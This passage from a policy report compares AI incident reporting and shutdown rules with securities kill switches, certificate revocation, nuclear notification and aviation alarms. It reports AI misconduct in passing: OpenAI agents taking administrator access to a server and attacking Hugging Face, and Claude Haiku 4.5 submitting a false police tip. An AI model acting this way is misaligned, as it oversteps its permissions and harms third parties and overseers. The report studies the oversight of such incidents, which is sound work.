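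The available protections are partial. Private parties can't sue under the RAISE Act, but they keep their rights under other laws, and the Act's exemption covers public-records requests, not court cases. In Europe, the Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbours", which would give some protection to a company that reports early and candidly. For emergencies, this protection could be narrow, covering only the warning and the reply to it without excusing the harm the model did.

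### Triggers that don't wait for harm

GovAI first recommends requiring developers to report near misses, incidents that could have done harm but didn't. It also wants reporting to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and it wants independent investigations of serious incidents. The European rules don't currently require outside investigations or require developers to share what they learn. GovAI would require developers to preserve specified data, make plans to fix their failures and submit to checks that they have done so. It also asks for more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, the only one of its recommendations that would have shortened the longest delay in July.

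On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator access to a shared server. A 72-hour deadline for reporting near misses would have required OpenAI to file a report by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report would probably have helped mainly inside OpenAI, because whoever filled in the form would have had to consider whether this was a server fault or a model acting outside its limits. An official who received the report would probably not have stopped the attack in three days.

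The Forum, by contrast, thinks voluntary channels are better for near misses and early warning signs, because a broad legal duty would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones and might discourage companies from sharing at all. The worry about volume is reasonable, especially for an office that is still hiring. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. OpenAI already belonged to the voluntary channel when it saw its agents misbehave in May, June and early July, and the public didn't hear about those episodes until August.

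Part of the trouble is that experts haven't agreed on what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed criteria for when an incident calls for an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order, starting with whether AI was a cause, and reaches one of three results: escalate, alert or discard. The most important departure from current law is that three kinds of event call for escalation before anybody knows of any harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The paper justifies this for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and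 irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. The idea is borrowed from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

Another criterion groups incidents that share a root cause, so several small ones can count as a large one. European financial firms already have to do this with computer failures. The criterion would have suited OpenAI's three episodes before the July attack, each of which looked manageable on its own.

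Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The method handled sudden, severe events well, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack with AI assistance. It was less decisive about an autonomous agent that pursued the wrong strategy, which got only an alert even though they class it under loss of control. It is therefore hard to be sure how the criteria would have classified the Hugging Face incident. The test is also limited evidence because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and applied their own criteria to them. Since the ten cases were picked for being notable, they can show that the criteria miss some incidents, but not how often the criteria would raise false alarms in routine use.

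### Plans filed in advance

People can use criteria to decide when to call, but the person who takes the call also needs to know what to do. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how several organisations would respond to one together. He writes that without preparation, organisations will have the important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

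Mengesha thinks the gap comes from incentives. Preparation benefits everybody a little, but the company that prepares bears the cost and gives up some freedom to improvise. Uncertainty makes this worse. He cites experiments, modelled on climate negotiations, in which players pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate.

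He proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as AI agents committing crimes at scale. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its plan required it to.

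Comparing plans might have caught the problem in the Medicare case. OpenAI's plan would have named a public inbox as the Australian contact, and the agency's plan would have shown that staff checked it once a day. A plan might also have listed the AI Safety Institute among the people to call on the first day. One drawback of the registry is that somebody has to keep hundreds of plans current as contacts and systems change. Mengesha concedes that badly set triggers do damage, because false alarms make a scheme less credible and missed incidents let the harm grow.

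In a 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies, RAND made more conventional recommendations. It recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. It also said governments should consider mandatory reporting, and give developers' employees safe ways to raise concerns. RAND urges speed because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices the danger. A rule that requires reporting only after harm is confirmed would be badly suited to such an emergency.

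### Are early reports reliable enough to be useful?

The Forum objects to short deadlines mainly because they can require a company to report the root cause and the extent of the damage before it knows them. The company will then either send an unreliable report or take investigators off the case to write it. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its silence towards Australia, saying it had wanted to finish investigating first.

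The July attack provides some support for this. In its early notice, Hugging Face guessed wrongly about where the intruder came from, which may have made OpenAI slower to suspect itself.

But the same notice prompted OpenAI to get in touch the next day. Its facts were sound and only its explanation was wrong, so a first report could leave the explanation out. On California's form, developers give a date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, none of which requires a finished investigation. They may amend their reports later in both states. According to the Future of Life Institute, an initial report under the European code is followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

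Early notice also gives a victim a chance to save its logs. According to act legal, the Commission reasons that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of the problem.

Some early warnings will be wrong, and checking them takes time. Suppose nine out of ten are mistaken and the recipient needs four hours to rule out each one. The recipient then spends 36 hours on mistaken warnings for every real one. That is a modest amount of work for an agency with a vulnerable public website if it learns about a break-in 29 days sooner. A two-person firm would find it much harder to spare the time, which is a reason to include a telephone number and a few log entries in the first message, so that the recipient can rule out a mistaken warning in minutes.

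## How securities trading and web certificates handle emergency stops

Share trading and website security both run on software that acts within seconds, and both have written rules for emergency stops. The trading rules rely mostly on automated checks to block bad orders before they reach the market. The website rules set deadlines for cancelling faulty security certificates and require the companies that issued them to respond to outsiders who report problems. Each industry has had a well-documented failure.

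### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

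The cause was a botched upgrade to Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router ran on eight servers. In late July a technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code used a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the completion signal.

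The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault. Other investors traded at distorted prices. Knight made up more than half of the trading in 37 of the stocks, and the price of each moved by more than 10%.

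Knight had some warning. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alarms and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them.

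Technical staff tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so they began to malfunction like the eighth.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and the SEC found that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem with the training run in September 2026. When staff disconnect a system first and diagnose it afterwards, they don't need to understand the fault to stop it. Knight's staff had to understand the fault to repair it, and they got it wrong.

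An automatic limit would have been faster still. The internal account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions built up at an even pace, they passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic cutoff at that level may have been too tight for a busy morning, but at the same pace, a $100 million cutoff would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million.

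### What brokers must have in place

Knight broke the market access rule, which the SEC had already created in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers. Their controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition.

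The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certification.

Knight had done its reviews, and its chief executive had signed a statement of compliance in March 2012. But the firm's original assessment mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive also didn't notice a drafting error in the statement, in which Knight claimed only to have "processes" to comply with the rule.

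Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices. It fixed that system but did not examine its controls more broadly. OpenAI made much the same mistake in July 2026, when it rebuilt the server its agents had taken over and then resumed the tests.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure cost Knight. The prospect of losing its own money should have been a much stronger incentive than the fine, but it wasn't enough. An AI developer has an even weaker incentive when its model harms strangers.

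### When an exchange stops trading

Exchanges can disconnect a member firm without relying on brokers' controls. After Knight's failure, several American exchanges also offered firms an optional kill switch. The firm sets a limit on its exposure in advance, and if the firm passes that limit, the exchange cancels its open orders and refuses new ones. This is technically simple because every order passes through the exchange's computers and identifies the firm that sent it.

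American exchanges also halt all share trading together when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. They have used the present thresholds since 2013:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes, if the fall happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15 minutes, if the fall happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | The rest of the day, at whatever time it happens |

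The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. Nobody has to decide whether to stop trading or argue about when to restart it. The halt gives investors time to think, so nobody has to prove that the danger has passed before trading resumes. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, had no restart date for almost three weeks.

A market-wide halt would not have helped with Knight, because the firm bought and sold in nearly equal amounts and its orders probably moved the index very little. The useful step was to disconnect Knight and let other firms keep trading.

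### What a certificate authority does

When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. The certificate is a small signed file that links the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Every browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If a criminal steals the bank's key, or gets an authority to issue a certificate for the bank's domain, customers may type their passwords into a fake site without seeing a warning.

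The authority must then revoke the certificate, which means publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any more. The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which authorities and browser makers vote. The August 2026 text of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) sets out three main duties:

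1. The authority must be able to receive and respond to problem reports at any hour of any day, and must publish clear instructions for sending them. Anyone may report.
2. Within 24 hours of a report, it must investigate and send preliminary findings to both the certificate's owner and the person who reported the problem.
3. It must revoke within 24 hours if, for example, somebody has stolen the key or the check on the domain was unreliable. For other faults, such as wrong information or misuse of the certificate, it has five days, though the rules recommend 24 hours.

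The revocation deadline runs from when the certificate authority receives the report, so the investigation uses up part of the time allowed. If somebody reports a stolen key on a Friday evening, and the evidence is sound, the authority must revoke the certificate by Saturday evening. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves more than 24 hours just to acknowledge a report of a security flaw.

A browser can ask the authority whether a certificate is still good, and the answer may remain valid for up to ten days. A browser that stored a favourable answer can keep accepting the certificate until that answer expires, even if the certificate has since been revoked. The certificate rules advise checking for revocation but don't require it. OpenAI's inference engines similarly rely on a stored permission until it expires.

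The Forum is also shortening the maximum life of certificates. It was once 398 days, has been 200 since March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A certificate stops working when it expires, even if nobody sends a notice. Forty-seven days is too long to wait in an emergency, but expiry limits the damage when a revocation fails to reach somebody.

### DigiCert misses its deadline

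In July 2024 DigiCert, a large certificate authority, had to revoke tens of thousands of certificates in one day because of a missing underscore. An authority can check that a customer controls a domain by asking the customer to add a random code to the domain's public address records. In one version of this check, the code must begin with an underscore so that it can never match a real web address. DigiCert (2024) explained that it had sometimes left the underscore out after a change to its systems in 2019. The codes were so long that an accidental match was practically impossible, but the check was still invalid under the rules, so the 24-hour deadline applied.

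An outsider had written to DigiCert's problem-report address several weeks earlier. The company investigated and found nothing wrong. DigiCert found the fault only after the outsider asked it to look again and other members of the Forum suggested a further review. A staffed contact address gets a report to the company, but somebody there still has to recognise the problem.

The fault affected 83,267 certificates held by 6,807 customers, according to The Hacker News (2024). The times below are in UTC and come from *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's public report on the delay.

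| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert files a first public report of the fault |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It identifies the certificates and tells customers it will revoke them within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer is asking a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to delay by up to 120 hours |
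| 30 July, 22:36 | The original deadline passes |
| 3 August, by 20:47 | DigiCert has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

The customer was Alegeus Technologies, which runs benefits portals for American companies. It sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract, according to the German technology site heise's *DigiCert*. Alegeus argued that revocation would impede access to healthcare accounts and expose it to penalties and lawsuits, while a seven-day delay would do little harm, according to the CA/Browser Forum's slides on the case, *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025). About 20 hours after DigiCert's warning, Alegeus obtained a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side. According to the slides, the court did not receive all the contract documents, and the Forum's rules require customers to accept that a certificate authority may revoke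 immediately.

The order protected only Alegeus, but DigiCert delayed revocation for nearly everyone. In its original notice, DigiCert had told customers that no extensions were possible. But 36 minutes before the deadline, DigiCert (2024) offered extra time to customers in "exceptional circumstances". So many applied that staff couldn't sort the urgent cases from the rest, and on 1 August the company postponed revocation for all customers except those who had already replaced their certificates.

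DigiCert was under pressure from more than the lawsuit. It had been discussing critical infrastructure with customers and browser makers since the early hours of 30 July. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, warned that the revocations might temporarily disrupt websites and services. Many customers hadn't seen DigiCert's notice within the day, some thought it was a phishing attempt, and most had no software to replace certificates automatically. heise reports that administrators at one large German telecommunications company worked extra shifts that Saturday to replace several thousand certificates.

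The DigiCert case is good evidence that a written deadline may not hold when customers depend on the service. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dangerous case, because waiting four more days over a missing underscore put almost nobody at risk. A certificate authority with proof of stolen keys would have a much better argument in court against a delay.

Arguably, DigiCert was right to wait and the rule was too inflexible. The rule is inflexible because a certificate authority judging its own mistake has a strong incentive to judge the danger small. But a rule that requires outages over harmless faults makes exceptions routine, and Google's Chrome team, which took part in the discussion of DigiCert's report, had already complained that delays were becoming routine.

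Participants in the discussion also disagreed about when the 24 hours began. DigiCert counted from when it had a list of the affected certificates, about 20 hours after its first public report. Counting from that report would have given customers less than four hours' notice. The same disagreement could arise under AI reporting laws whose deadlines run from "discovery".

### Repairing the rules

The Forum's slides proposed that authorities should have to contest such court orders, and that the industry should consider seeking sanctions against customers who obtain them. DigiCert declined to promise that it would never delay again.

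The industry has since agreed to prepare better for mass revocations. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires every certificate authority to have a plan for them and test it once a year. Certificate issuers voted for the ballot 29 to none, with one abstention. Each plan needs measurable thresholds for activating it, current contact details for customers, named roles and target times. Auditors can see the plans, but they aren't public. The rules accept a discussion exercise as a test and don't allow tests on customers' active certificates. A successful test therefore shows that staff know what to do, but not that thousands of customers could replace their certificates in time.

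The deadlines are still under discussion. In November 2025, members of the CA/Browser Forum were reviewing a draft to improve the revocation rules, according to its *2025-11-20 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2025). Other Forum minutes describe a proposal to let authorities state in advance which parts of their published practices carry a different deadline. Members had noticed that when an authority describes its practices in more detail, it has more ways to violate that description and then has to revoke certificates. AI developers have the same reason to keep their shutdown promises vague, because a detailed promise is easier to break.

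### Withdrawing trust from an authority

In practice, browser makers enforce the rules for certificate authorities. They can remove an authority from the browser's built-in list of trusted authorities. The browser then warns visitors away from websites that use that authority's certificates, so its customers have to get certificates elsewhere.

About a month before DigiCert's trouble, Chrome announced that it would remove the certificate authority Entrust, citing "a pattern of compliance failures" and broken promises to improve. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) reports that many of those failures were late revocations, and suggests that DigiCert was anxious to avoid the same reputation.

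This threat is strong against a certificate authority that keeps breaking the rules, but it does little to get a particular certificate revoked quickly. Chrome's team told DigiCert that the team had no power to grant an exception and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. It also said that one delay would not by itself be cause for enforcement.

| Stop | Who triggers it | Who can force it | Speed | Tests |
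|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's own controls | Software, at limits the broker sets | The SEC can punish a broker that lacks them | Before the order leaves the firm | Periodic, with a yearly review |
| Cutting off one broker | The exchange, or the broker's preset limit | The exchange | Immediate for new orders | Unknown |
| Market-wide halt | A fall in the S&P 500 | Exchange rules, automatically | Immediate | Designated firms join an industry test at least yearly |
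| Certificate revocation | The authority, often after an outside report | Browser makers, indirectly | 24 hours or 5 days; stored answers can add up to 10 days | Yearly, without touching active certificates |
| Removal of an authority | A browser maker | The browser maker | Slow, usually after repeated failures | Unknown |

### What AI services could borrow

Numerical limits would catch some harmful AI behaviour but miss much of it. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged fewer than three recorded actions a minute, or about 17,600 over four and a half days. A rate limit low enough to stop them would also constantly stop ordinary coding agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police by submitting a single web form. An exchange can detect danger from a price or a position, but the same web request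 may be routine maintenance or a break-in, depending on whose server receives it.

Limits suit agents that pay bills, delete records or create accounts, because a business knows roughly how often an agent should do these things. The market access rule is a useful precedent for deciding who should set the limits. It makes the broker responsible for orders that customers send through its connection. The AI equivalent would make the company that gives an agent its credentials responsible for checking the agent's actions before they reach the payment system or database. The model's developer can't easily do this from its own servers.

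An exchange is also a single point that every order placed on it must pass through. A developer has a similar point for its model's output, or several if cloud companies also host the model. But the agent acts beyond that point, on machines that belong to customers and third parties.

Web certificates resemble AI services more closely than securities trading does, because outsiders often find the fault and many businesses depend on the product. Their great advantage is that every certificate names the authority that issued it, so anyone who finds a bad one immediately knows whom to contact. Hugging Face had no such way to know whom to contact in July 2026, so a round-the-clock contact at OpenAI wouldn't have helped it.

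The contact rules would be fairly easy to copy. A developer could staff a reporting address at all hours and commit to giving each reporter preliminary findings within a day. During an attack, the developer would still need to suspend the suspected account much sooner. Exchanges' short halts suggest that brief suspensions would make this decision easier, since suspending one account for 15 minutes does little harm if the alarm is false. However, a suspended agent should stay off until somebody has checked it, rather than restart automatically as trading does after a halt.

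The browser makers' role would be harder to reproduce for AI. Cloud companies could refuse to host a developer that repeatedly failed to stop dangerous models, but they earn money from selling those models. A business that switches to another AI model may also have to rebuild and retest its product, whereas a website can replace its certificate with an equivalent one from another authority. A threat to cut off a major developer would therefore be less believable.

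AI developers should also expect customers to go to court. A hospital group about to lose an essential model could seek the kind of order Alegeus obtained. California's proposal to keep a shutdown order in force during an appeal covers only state orders, so it wouldn't protect a developer that withdrew a model voluntarily. Withdrawing a model quickly offers some protection, since Alegeus needed about 20 hours to get its order and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in one evening. A judge could still order the developer to restore the service, and the developer would then need a contract that clearly allowed the withdrawal and a lawyer ready to explain the danger.

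## How nuclear power and aviation stop operations and raise the alarm

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and an aircraft can't stop until it has somewhere to land. In both industries, the order to stop is therefore only the start of the response, whereas cancelling a share order leaves nothing running. Both industries also have to warn other organisations quickly, and both changed their procedures after disasters in which the warnings came late.

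### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons. An emergency shutdown, called a trip or a scram, puts all the rods into the core at once, which ends the chain reaction.

In the most common American design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip, or rapid shutdown, cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. A power cut also drops the rods, so the reactor shuts down if it loses power.

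Sensors can shut down the reactor without anyone's approval. They measure things such as the reactor's power, pressure and coolant flow. In a typical arrangement, the reactor shuts down when the readings from two out of four sensors pass a limit, so one broken sensor doesn't cause a false shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

Operators can also trip the reactor by hand without asking a manager or the regulator. Grid operators make this easier by keeping enough spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of the grid's largest plant. If an AI developer's customers had fallbacks that had been tested, the developer could similarly let its duty staff shut down a model without asking for approval.

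In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a departure from the operating limits in the plant's licence before reporting it. The plant must then report the departure within an hour, under *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules.

On 22 February 1983, an automatic trip failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey because the circuit breakers didn't respond to the signal. An operator happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, which hid the fault. The breakers failed again three days later, and the operator shut the reactor down about 30 seconds after the signal. A reactor operator who sees a trip signal can press the button first and find out later what went wrong. OpenAI's staff didn't do this when their automatic stop failed in September 2026.

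### The heat that remains

The fragments of split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. If a reactor has run for $T$ seconds at power $P_0$, a standard approximation for the power $P$ remaining $t$ seconds after shutdown is

$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.066\left(t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right).$$

A reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year still produces about 190 megawatts one second after shutdown, 32 after an hour and 14 after a day. Something must carry that heat away or the fuel will melt.

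At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. A tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted even though the emergency shutdown had worked.

The closest equivalent for an AI agent is cleaning up its scripts and passwords, but no formula estimates how much clean-up remains.

### An answering service at Three Mile Island

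The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shaped the American notification rules. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor there shut down automatically within ten seconds of the first fault, but a valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The Three Mile Island plant declared a general emergency at 7:24 a.m. When its staff telephoned the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they reached an answering service, and the officials it tried to contact were on their way to work. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the NRC learned of the accident only when that office opened at 7:45.

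Eleven months later, the NRC (1980) required plants to telephone its operations centre within one hour of a significant event, with immediate effect. The NRC was also rewriting its emergency planning rules, and in January 1980 it held four regional workshops on them with state and local officials, power companies and the public.

### Thirty minutes from the instruments to the neighbours

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* requires every nuclear plant to sort emergencies into the same four classes. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2022) explains the lower three to residents. A "notification of unusual event" is a minor problem with no expected release of radioactive material. In an "alert", small amounts could escape inside the plant. In a "site area emergency", small amounts could escape near the plant, and sirens will sound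 if the public needs to act. The highest class is a "general emergency".

The time limits come from those regulations and from the NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response*:

| Step | Time allowed | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and declare the emergency | 15 minutes | Instruments show that conditions have passed a threshold |
| Notify state and local authorities | 15 minutes | Declaration |
| Advise them on sheltering or evacuation | 15 minutes | Declaration of a general emergency |
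| Notify the NRC | Immediately after the state and local authorities, and within 1 hour | Declaration |
| Switch on the data link to the NRC | As soon as possible, and within 1 hour | Declaration of an alert or higher |
| Begin alerting the public, if urgent | About 15 minutes, as a design goal | Officials learn that the situation is urgent |
| Report an unplanned trip of a running reactor without an emergency | 4 hours | The trip |

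A nuclear plant should therefore notify state and local authorities, who may have to evacuate a town, within 30 minutes of the first clear reading, and the NRC within 75 minutes. The AI reporting laws, by contrast, put the regulator first.

The first clock also starts unusually early, when the evidence becomes available to operators, so they can't gain time by being slow to interpret it. The regulations explicitly forbid treating the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. After that, the plant must keep reporting. Unlike OpenAI in the Medicare case, it has to report even behaviour that its staff don't understand.

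Staff can classify an emergency this quickly because the thresholds are set in advance. The person on shift only has to compare a reading, such as the pressure in the building around the reactor, with its threshold. The company first agrees on the thresholds with state and local authorities, and the NRC approves them. The company then reviews them with the state and local authorities every year.

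### Lines that somebody tests

The plant calls the NRC on a dedicated Emergency Notification System. If that is down, it must use another telephone or any other method that works. A duty official called the Headquarters Operations Officer takes the reports, according to the NRC. The NRC can ask the plant to keep the line open throughout the event. It also receives a limited set of readings directly from the plant's computer, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the company chooses to tell it. The officials in RAND's European exercises had no such direct data on the fictional FlowGPT.

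Each nuclear plant must name an emergency coordinator who handles contact with outside authorities. Its communication plans must list the titles of the people in charge at both ends of each link, and their alternates. The plant must also have a way to authenticate messages to outside agencies, to guard against hoaxes. The company must show that staff with emergency duties on a shift won't have other work that stops them from doing those duties in time. It tests its communication lines to neighbouring governments and the NRC every month.

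Authority is also divided in advance. The company classifies the emergency and raises the alarm, while state and local authorities decide what the public should do, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

Every two years, each site must exercise its own emergency plan and take part in a full exercise with the outside authorities. The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle. At least one must involve an attack on the plant, and another must involve little or no release of radioactive material, so that staff also practise recognising when the public doesn't need to do anything. Companies must submit the scenarios to the NRC at least 60 days ahead and design them so that participants don't simply act out responses they have learned to expect. They must correct any weaknesses found in the review afterwards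 and repeat any exercise that didn't test the plan properly.

These rules have kept changing. A revision in the Federal Register (2011) responded partly to security problems officials identified after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed allowing every type of reactor to use performance-based emergency planning, in which a company generally demonstrates a result instead of following a fixed method. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. Newer rules for advanced reactors, also in the eCFR, keep the one-hour limit for notifying the NRC.

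### 11 September 2001

On September 11, 2001, hijackers took over four airliners. Aviation authorities grounded all civilian flights in the United States that morning, but the same morning also produced aviation's best-documented failure to raise the alarm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a procedure for getting military help. A coordinator at its headquarters would contact the Pentagon, which would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense before sending fighters.

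*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), from the official inquiry, judged this procedure "unsuited in every respect" for the attacks. The procedure was designed for hijackings in which the aircraft would be easy to identify and there would be time to work through the chain of command. The table gives the Commission's times, in Eastern time.

| Flight | What air traffic control knew | Military air defence hears | Crash |
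|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | Boston controllers know of the hijacking at 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | New York controllers suspect a hijacking at 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | Controllers lose the aircraft at 8:56 | 9:34, and only that it is missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | FAA headquarters knows of the hijacking at 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

On 11 September 2001, the longest warning the military got about any of the hijacked planes was about nine minutes. It got that warning because Boston controllers ignored the procedure and called the regional air defence centre directly. The fighters took off at 8:53, after the plane had already hit the World Trade Center.

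At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's national command centre whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The command centre told them that people well above them had to decide. Nobody at headquarters made the request before the aircraft crashed 27 minutes later.

The people who needed to talk to each other were on different conference calls. Pentagon operators had trouble with equipment and secure telephone numbers while trying to add the FAA to their call. When an FAA representative finally joined at 10:17, it helped little because that person had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers.

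Some early information was also wrong. At 9:21 the FAA told air defence staff that American 11, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still flying and heading towards Washington, and they sent fighters after it. This error is a fair argument for checking reports before acting, but the military lost far more time because other reports never arrived.

A large military exercise was under way that day, and one of the first questions air defence staff asked was whether the Boston call was part of it. The Commission still found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because extra people were on duty.

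Landing the other aircraft went much better. At 9:42 the command centre learned from news reports that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, yet about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. Sliney's staff could reach every control centre, and the controllers were already talking to the pilots, who all knew how to land. The request for fighters, by contrast, had to pass between two organisations with separate chains of command.

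### A conference call that never ends

The FAA now keeps a conference line, the Domestic Events Network, open around the clock. It connects the FAA's regional control centres with the military and other agencies, so a controller who sees something strange can report it on a call already in progress. AI developers, cloud companies and national cybersecurity agencies could run something similar quite cheaply.

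Such lines need testing. In May 2025 an FAA official told a Senate committee that a separate hotline, between the Pentagon and the control tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport, had not worked since March 2022. The FAA learned this only that month, when controllers ordered two airliners to abort their landings because of an Army helicopter flight. A monthly test like the one at nuclear plants would have revealed the fault about three years earlier.

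### Grounding the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, faulty sensor data led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

China grounded the model on 11 March, about 19 hours after the second crash, and Indonesia did so the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and India followed on 12 March. Canada and the United States waited until 13 March, about three and a half days after the crash.

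China's regulator pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA had the same facts but wanted evidence of a shared cause. On 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify grounding. The next day, refined satellite tracking showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways, and investigators had found supporting evidence in the wreckage. The FAA grounded the model within hours.

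China could judge that the risk was too high without knowing the cause, because two similar crashes of a new model within five months were already strong evidence of a problem, and another crash could kill hundreds of people. Waiting for data is still a reasonable principle, because a regulator that grounds aircraft on suspicion will sometimes disrupt travel for nothing.

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A congressional committee disclosed the estimate a year later. The FAA had warned pilots about the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, although it had the legal power to ground the MAX throughout.

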